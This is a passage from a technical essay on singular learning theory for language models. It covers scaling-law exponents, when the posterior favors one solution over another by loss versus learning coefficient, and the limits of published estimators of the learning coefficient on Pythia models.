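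Everett and Qiu's runs reached 5,120 tokens per parameter for a model with 51 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate separately for every run length, which removes one weakness of the earlier work. The best period for averaging squared gradients in AdamW grew from 20 updates at 20 tokens per parameter to 1,280 updates at 2,560 tokens per parameter. They also found it hard to separate the exponent from the limiting loss, and they were more confident in the differences between optimizers than in the exponents themselves.

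Across these studies, the fitted exponent sometimes rises with longer training, but for language it stays well below 1.

### Where the curve should bend

The earlier regression with curvatures i^(−a) gives an estimate of how much data a model would need before its loss curve bends. In that regression, excess loss falls as n^(1/a − 1) until n is near dᵃ, and then the decay exponent approaches 1. Setting β = 1 − 1/a gives a = 1/(1−β), so the bend should come at about d^(β/(1−β)) tokens per parameter.

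| β | a | 150 million parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1.32 | 380 | 1,300 | 2,700 |
| 0.285 | 1.40 | 1,800 | 8,800 | 21,000 |
| 0.366 | 1.58 | 52,000 | 520,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.41 | 1.69 | 480,000 | 7.6 million | 34 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 150 million | 8 billion | 70 billion |

The estimate is very sensitive to β. For a model of Chinchilla's size, replacing the 2022 exponent with the 2024 refit, which uses the same experiments, moves the bend by a factor of 86. LLaMA-3 8B would be past the bend if β were 0.24, but would have less than half a percent of the data needed to reach it if β were 0.366. The longest runs of Sardana and colleagues' smallest model would be well past the bend with the 2022 exponent and far short of it with the refit.

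The link between β and a also assumes noisy data, which is closer to text than noise-free data is. The labels in Bahri and colleagues' linear model have no noise, so β = a − 1 and the bend comes near one sample per parameter.

A more serious problem is that the estimate uses only the exponent and ignores the size of the data term. With a = 1.58 and curvatures of exactly i^(−a), a Chinchilla-sized regression would have an excess loss of 0.00004 nats, about 1/1,900 of the measured data term. Multiplying every curvature by about 150,000 would make the power law match the measured term, but the data would then resolve the flattest direction much sooner. The bend would move from 1,800,000 tokens per parameter to about 12, or to about 8 with the 2022 constants.

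In that case, the exponent for a 70-billion-parameter model would be about 0.84 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.99 at 640, and the curves for smaller models would bend even earlier. The over-training studies found no such bend. A Bayesian regression with a power-law spectrum can therefore reproduce the measured exponent or the measured size of the data term, but not both. The simplest explanation is that incomplete optimization accounts for much of the term. The part that would remain for a Bayesian learner could then be much smaller and have a different exponent, so we cannot tell from these learning curves where it would start to fall as 1/n.

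## Reading the tradeoff between loss and learning coefficient

Learning curves do not determine the value of λ for a language model. Most alignment uses of the formula do not need that value, because they only concern which of two solutions the posterior favors. That depends on the difference between the solutions' losses and the difference between their learning coefficients.

### Where two solutions change places

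Suppose solution B predicts the training text better than solution A by ΔL nats per token, but its learning coefficient is larger by Δλ. If we keep only the two leading terms of the local free energy, B has the larger share of the posterior once nΔL exceeds Δλ log n. The two therefore change places when

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) explains this in terms of code length. Solution B takes more nats to specify but fewer to encode each token, so it gives the shorter message if there are enough tokens. With Δλ = 1 million and ΔL = 0.0001, B's message becomes shorter at about 260 billion tokens.

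For a run on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Moonshot used for Kimi K2, log n is 30.3 and n/log n is 4.9 × 10¹¹, so a very small loss gap offsets a given difference in λ.

| Difference in λ | Cost over the whole run (nats) | Offsetting loss gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million | 30 million | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 billion | 30 billion | 0.002 |
| 35 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.07 |

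The last row is the largest difference possible in a model with 70 billion parameters, since λ cannot exceed d/2.

A gap of 2 × 10⁻⁶ nats is hard even to detect. If the two solutions' log probabilities for a token differ with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, reducing the standard error to half the gap takes 10 billion held-out tokens. The most accurate scaling law in the previous section had an average error of 0.4 percent, or 0.008 nats on a loss of 2.

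The switch is also abrupt. Near the crossover in the second row, adding 5 million tokens to 15 trillion changes the posterior odds by a factor of about 18,000.

If the two losses are exactly equal, this kind of crossover never happens. The simpler solution, with the smaller λ, has the lower free energy at every n, except that the constants in the free energy may favor the other one at first. If the losses differ at all, enough data favors the better fit, however complex it is.

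### General algorithms and heuristics

Urdshals and colleagues point out that a network can reach a given loss by memorizing its data, which uses much of its capacity, or by finding a general solution that needs few weights. Telling the two apart matters for alignment because it would help predict how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. A language model might likewise rely on a general algorithm or on a large collection of heuristics, each handling a particular kind of text. If every heuristic needs its own weights, the collection has the larger λ, and at equal loss the posterior puts more probability on the algorithm.

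On a large corpus, though, this preference does little to exclude heuristics. A heuristic that needs 1,000 weights and applies to one token in a million adds 500 to λ, which raises the free energy by about 15,000 nats over 15 trillion tokens. It applies 15 million times, so it lowers the free energy overall if it reduces the loss by more than about 0.001 nats each time. The posterior would favor a model without it only if the general algorithm already captured almost all of the same pattern.

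The closest experimental case is *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only after much more training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) treats grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a larger λ to a generalizing solution with a smaller one. Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with a squaring activation to add numbers modulo a prime p. Estimates of λ during training tracked when the networks began to generalize.

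They also derived exact coefficients. For a generic solution with K hidden units, and K not too large, λ is K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,000, that is 79,000, only slightly below d/2 = 79,500, because the only redundancy in a generic solution is that each unit can be rescaled. A solution that effectively uses just 100 distinct units would have a λ of 7,900, provided it meets some further conditions, so the reduction comes from the solution's structure and not from the architecture.

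These networks are even further from the large-n limit than language models are. There are only 2,809 possible sums modulo 53, so λ log n would be more than 220 nats per example, although guessing uniformly among the 53 answers gives a loss of only about 4 nats. Cullen and colleagues also distinguish which solution the posterior concentrates on from when gradient descent moves to it, and their theory covers only the first. Grokking happens over many passes through a fixed dataset, whereas in single-epoch pretraining the number of tokens grows with every update.

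### Does a small λ mean a simple solution?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects that the theory does not link a small λ to a simple function. The functions a Bayesian network favors depend on its prior and on how its parameters map to functions, and the theorem holds for almost any choice of either. Skalse thinks simple functions probably do tend to have small λ in neural networks, but regards this as an extra assumption that provides most of the explanation.

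Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 parameters, in which the coefficient of xᵏ is a product of k + 1 of them. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial, because each coefficient adds ½ whether or not it is zero. This contradicts Skalse's argument that more complex polynomials have a smaller λ because more directions leave them unchanged. The multiplicity m is 11 for a constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favors the constant.

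An even smaller example still supports the objection, however. Let f(x) = (1 − u²)x², with a single parameter u. The function x² corresponds to u = 0, where the loss grows as u⁴ and λ is ¼. The zero function corresponds to u = 1 or −1, where the loss is locally quadratic and λ is ½. Most people would call the zero function simpler, even though its λ is larger.

A commenter on the post accepted that such models exist but replied that λ measures how precisely the parameters of a particular model must be set to represent a particular distribution, and was never meant to measure complexity in this absolute sense. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but the alignment application still has no guarantee that the general algorithm has the smaller λ.

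In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) give a clearer idea of what λ depends on. They let a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, make occasional mistakes when it reads a program's code. The probabilities of these mistakes are continuous parameters, and each exact program is a point in the parameter space. The second derivatives of the loss at that point depend on how much an error in each part of the code changes the output for each input. If errors in two parts of the code always change the output in the same way, the loss has a flat direction.

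Two programs with identical outputs can therefore have different λ, and the posterior can assign higher probability to one of them. This supports the hope that λ carries some information about a network's internal workings. But the posterior favors tolerance of errors. A program that corrects its own mistakes as it runs has a flatter loss, even though the correction requires extra components. Overlapping heuristics that compensate for each other's errors might have a flatter loss for the same reason, while a compact algorithm that relies on every weight would not.

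### When the corrections change the winner

The crossover condition also doesn't account for how much data each weight receives. Suppose a general algorithm depends on 2 million weights and uses them for every token, while a collection of heuristics depends on 4 million weights that each matter for one token in a billion. Their learning coefficients are 1 million and 2 million, so if their losses are equal, the formula gives the algorithm a free energy 30 million nats lower.

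Over 15 trillion tokens, however, each of the heuristics' weights gets only 15,000 tokens' worth of evidence. With a quadratic loss, a prior variance of 1, and a curvature of 1 on the tokens where a weight matters, the complexity costs are

- general algorithm: 1,000,000 × log(1 + n) = 30.3 million nats
- heuristics: 2,000,000 × log(1 + n/10⁹) = 19.2 million nats

The heuristics are now ahead by 11 million nats, and the algorithm would overtake them only at about 10¹⁸ tokens. Replacing λ with the effective coefficient λ(n) in the crossover condition does not correct the ranking, because both slopes have almost reached their limits at 15 trillion tokens and the condition still favors the algorithm. A correct ranking requires comparing the loss accumulated over training.

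A difference of 30 million nats is also small compared with the remainders that grow with d. In the earlier example with a quartic loss and as many parameters as Chinchilla, Laplace's method was off by 145 million nats. If errors of that size differed by a quarter between two regions of a network, the difference could reverse the regions' order.

A region's free energy is at least n times the lowest training loss inside it. The better-fitting solution therefore has lower free energy whenever its total advantage in training loss exceeds its own complexity term, whatever the other solution's λ. This holds at every n and needs no asymptotics.

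In the regression from the earlier sections, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion samples, the total complexity penalty is 188 billion nats, or 0.013 nats per sample. If the penalty for a language model is similar, a solution whose loss is lower by more than 0.013 nats per token also has the lower free energy. In the example with the heuristics, the algorithm would regain the lower free energy if its loss were lower by only 7 × 10⁻⁷ nats. For gaps between those two figures, which solution has the lower free energy depends on complexity penalties that nobody can yet calculate for a transformer.

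The comparison is also difficult in practice because training produces one solution. The competing solution is usually hypothetical, so neither its loss nor its λ is known.

### The estimator and its temperature

Researchers can at least try to measure λ for the solution they have. The estimator of Lau and colleagues is

λ̂(w\*) = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w\*))

where w\* is the trained setting and E is the average over settings w drawn with a density proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²). The *inverse temperature* β controls how strongly the loss pulls on the draws, and γ controls how strongly they are tied to w\*.

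If the volume of settings with excess loss at most ε shrinks as ε^λ, the integral that normalizes this density is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ). Differentiating its logarithm gives an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. In the limit, this works for any β, as long as nβ is large enough to keep the draws where the volume law holds. Watanabe uses β = 1/log n because the average of nLₙ(w) then has the same leading terms as the free energy. With this choice, nβ would be 4.9 × 10¹¹ for 15 trillion tokens.

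Published runs are nowhere near that. The Pythia models in the table are a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training.

| Runs | Network | nβ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and Lau | small ReLU network, 100 to 100,000 samples | 22 to 8,700 | 1 |
| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters | 30 | 300 |
| Ji and colleagues, main sweep | Pythia-1B | 1.77 | 0.012 to 0.1 |
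| Ji and colleagues, library settings | Pythia-1B | 636 and 1,700 | 100 |

Furman and Lau used β = 1/log n, with n equal to the size of their small datasets. Their estimates agreed with those of a slower sampler that computes gradients on all the data. Ji and colleagues' value of 636 for nβ also comes from n/log n, but their n is the 5,475 positions at which they scored the model, not the number of training tokens. Urdshals and colleagues say that β = 1/log n did not allow stable estimates in their setting. They acknowledge that the estimates change with β and that the theory does not yet explain how much, so they keep the settings the same and compare only checkpoints of a single model.

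At nβ = 30, the sampler behaves like a learner that has seen 30 tokens, with a prior centered on the trained weights. In the quadratic formula, a direction contributes nearly ½ to the estimated learning coefficient only if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), which is 10 in Urdshals and colleagues' settings.

This can hide the structures that alignment researchers want to find. In the example above, with a prior variance of 1 and nβ = 30, the estimate would be 968,000 for the general algorithm and 0.06 for the heuristics, whose λ is twice as large.

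### Compressibility in the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent check on these estimates. They first assumed that the model contains the true distribution and that the samples are independent. Under these assumptions, they proved that a code can send a description of the model and then the data, with a total length that exceeds the ideal code's by the complexity terms of Watanabe's formula plus a bounded remainder. A less formal argument links λ to rounding the weights. If the loss may rise by at most ε, and the weight settings within that limit occupy a volume of ε^λ, then each of the d weights needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits.

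They clipped the weights of a Pythia checkpoint to a range and rounded each one to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. They chose the range that kept the loss lowest, then found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. Over a broad stretch of training, the number of intervals in that grid rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of at least 0.98 for each model.

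The impressive fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because both quantities increase steadily during training in most of the models, and any two such quantities will correlate strongly. A plot of the grid size against the training step looked much the same. Urdshals and colleagues also left some checkpoints out of the fits. Their argument predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of intervals, not for the number itself, although the two are hard to tell apart over a short range.

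Other kinds of compression matched the learning coefficient estimates less closely. Networks with larger estimates were mostly harder to compress by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, but this relationship flattened out late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Adding noise proportional to each weight did more damage to networks with larger estimates, as expected. The pattern was less clear for noise of a fixed size, probably because the weights changed in size.

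The estimates were only in the hundreds for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues list among the method's serious problems. Because λ̂ is 30 times the average rise in loss, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' loss was on average 3.3 nats per token higher than the trained network's, and an estimate of 250 means it was 8.3 higher. Guessing uniformly from Pythia's vocabulary of 50,304 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token. These increases are too large for the sampled networks to be nearly equivalent to the trained one, so the estimates measure how much the sampling damaged the network.

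### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues measured this directly on their bracket-matching task. They recorded how far the sampler moved the weights and what pushed them, at four checkpoints, for the whole network and for five of Pythia-1B's 144 components (attention heads and feedforward blocks).

With the settings of the main sweep, the weights typically ended up 4.8 times their own size away from where they started. In each step, the loss gradient term was about a hundred-thousandth as large as the random noise. For the whole network at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats. When Ji and colleagues removed the gradient term, it rose to 11.6, so most of the result came from the noise.

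The software library's standard settings, with γ = 100, did not solve the problem. The weights still moved by three to seven times their size, and no sampling chain ended in the region where the network's predictions stay nearly the same. At the smaller of two step sizes, the median estimate of λ was −172, although λ cannot be negative. The sampler had in effect trained the network further on the evaluation batch and lowered its loss below the starting value.

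Constraining the weights more tightly replaces this problem with another. Keeping them within about 5 percent of their size requires a γ of around 700,000, at which the loss has no noticeable influence and the draws reproduce the prior. Raising nβ would restore the influence of the loss, but the sampler would then need tiny steps to handle the steepest directions and would hardly move along the others. In separate runs with a more careful sampler, Ji and colleagues found that many of the chains that failed their convergence checks were at inverse temperatures of 100,000 or more. The theoretical value for 15 trillion tokens is about 5 million times larger than 100,000.

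They solved this by keeping the draws inside the region where predictions are preserved and computing the curvatures there directly. When the loss has little influence compared with the prior, the estimate in that region is proportional to the sum of all the curvatures. A component with one very steep direction can then get the same estimate as a component with thousands of mild ones, although their λ would be very different. The estimate starts to reflect the number of directions only at much larger nβ.

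Checkpoints from the middle of a run add a further complication because the network is not at a minimum. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates that when the loss is linear with gradient g, the estimated learning coefficient is −(nβ)²|g|²/γ. With nβ = 30, γ = 300 and a gradient of length 1, the estimate is −3, even though the loss has no curvature. The final checkpoint in single-epoch pretraining has the same problem, because the loss is still falling when the run ends.

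### What a coarse estimate can still do

An estimate can be useful without equaling the asymptotic λ. The rounding experiment allowed the loss to rise by 0.5 nats, so the relevant volume is the one at that coarse scale, not in the limit ε → 0. A coarse estimate that predicts how far a network can be compressed measures a real property of the network.

Coarse estimates of λ can also rank training procedures. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even in runs that could no longer be distinguished by training loss because it had reached zero. They do not know the network's true λ and rely only on comparing the estimates. In small transformers, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used the estimates to mark stages of learning.

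Ji and colleagues provide the most demanding test, because they had identified by other means which components Pythia-1B uses to match brackets. At the final checkpoint, estimates made inside the safe region had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the importance of the 144 components, measured by the effect of setting each component's output to zero. Doubling or halving nβ or the size of the region hardly changed how the estimates ranked the components. But for brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

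During training, changes in the sum of a component's curvatures also tracked changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole network, since replacing the component's own importance with the typical importance of all components gave almost the same figure, 0.50.

The choice of units can even reverse a trend, because a coarse estimate of λ changes under smooth changes of coordinates, though the true λ does not. When Ji and colleagues measured displacements relative to the final weights, the summed curvature of one feedforward block fell from 2.8 at the start of training to 0.5 at the end. When they measured displacements relative to the weights at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Noise in the loss measurements can also distort a trend. Cai estimated complexity from the variance of the loss in five small networks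 trained on handwritten digits, and the uncorrected values fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every network. After subtracting the noise caused by small batches, which made up 78 percent of the value at epoch 40, Cai found a dip followed by a rise.

A coarse estimate can support comparisons between similar networks if all are measured with the same settings and units, and the result holds when those are changed. It cannot supply the Δλ in the crossover condition. If we took an estimated difference of 300 between two solutions literally, a loss gap of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token would offset it at 15 trillion tokens, and complexity would practically never matter. But the count of directions in Ji and colleagues' components grew roughly as the 0.6 power of nβ. If that growth continued from nβ = 30 to the theoretical value, the difference would become more than a million times larger, and the offsetting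 loss gap would be almost 0.001 nats per token.
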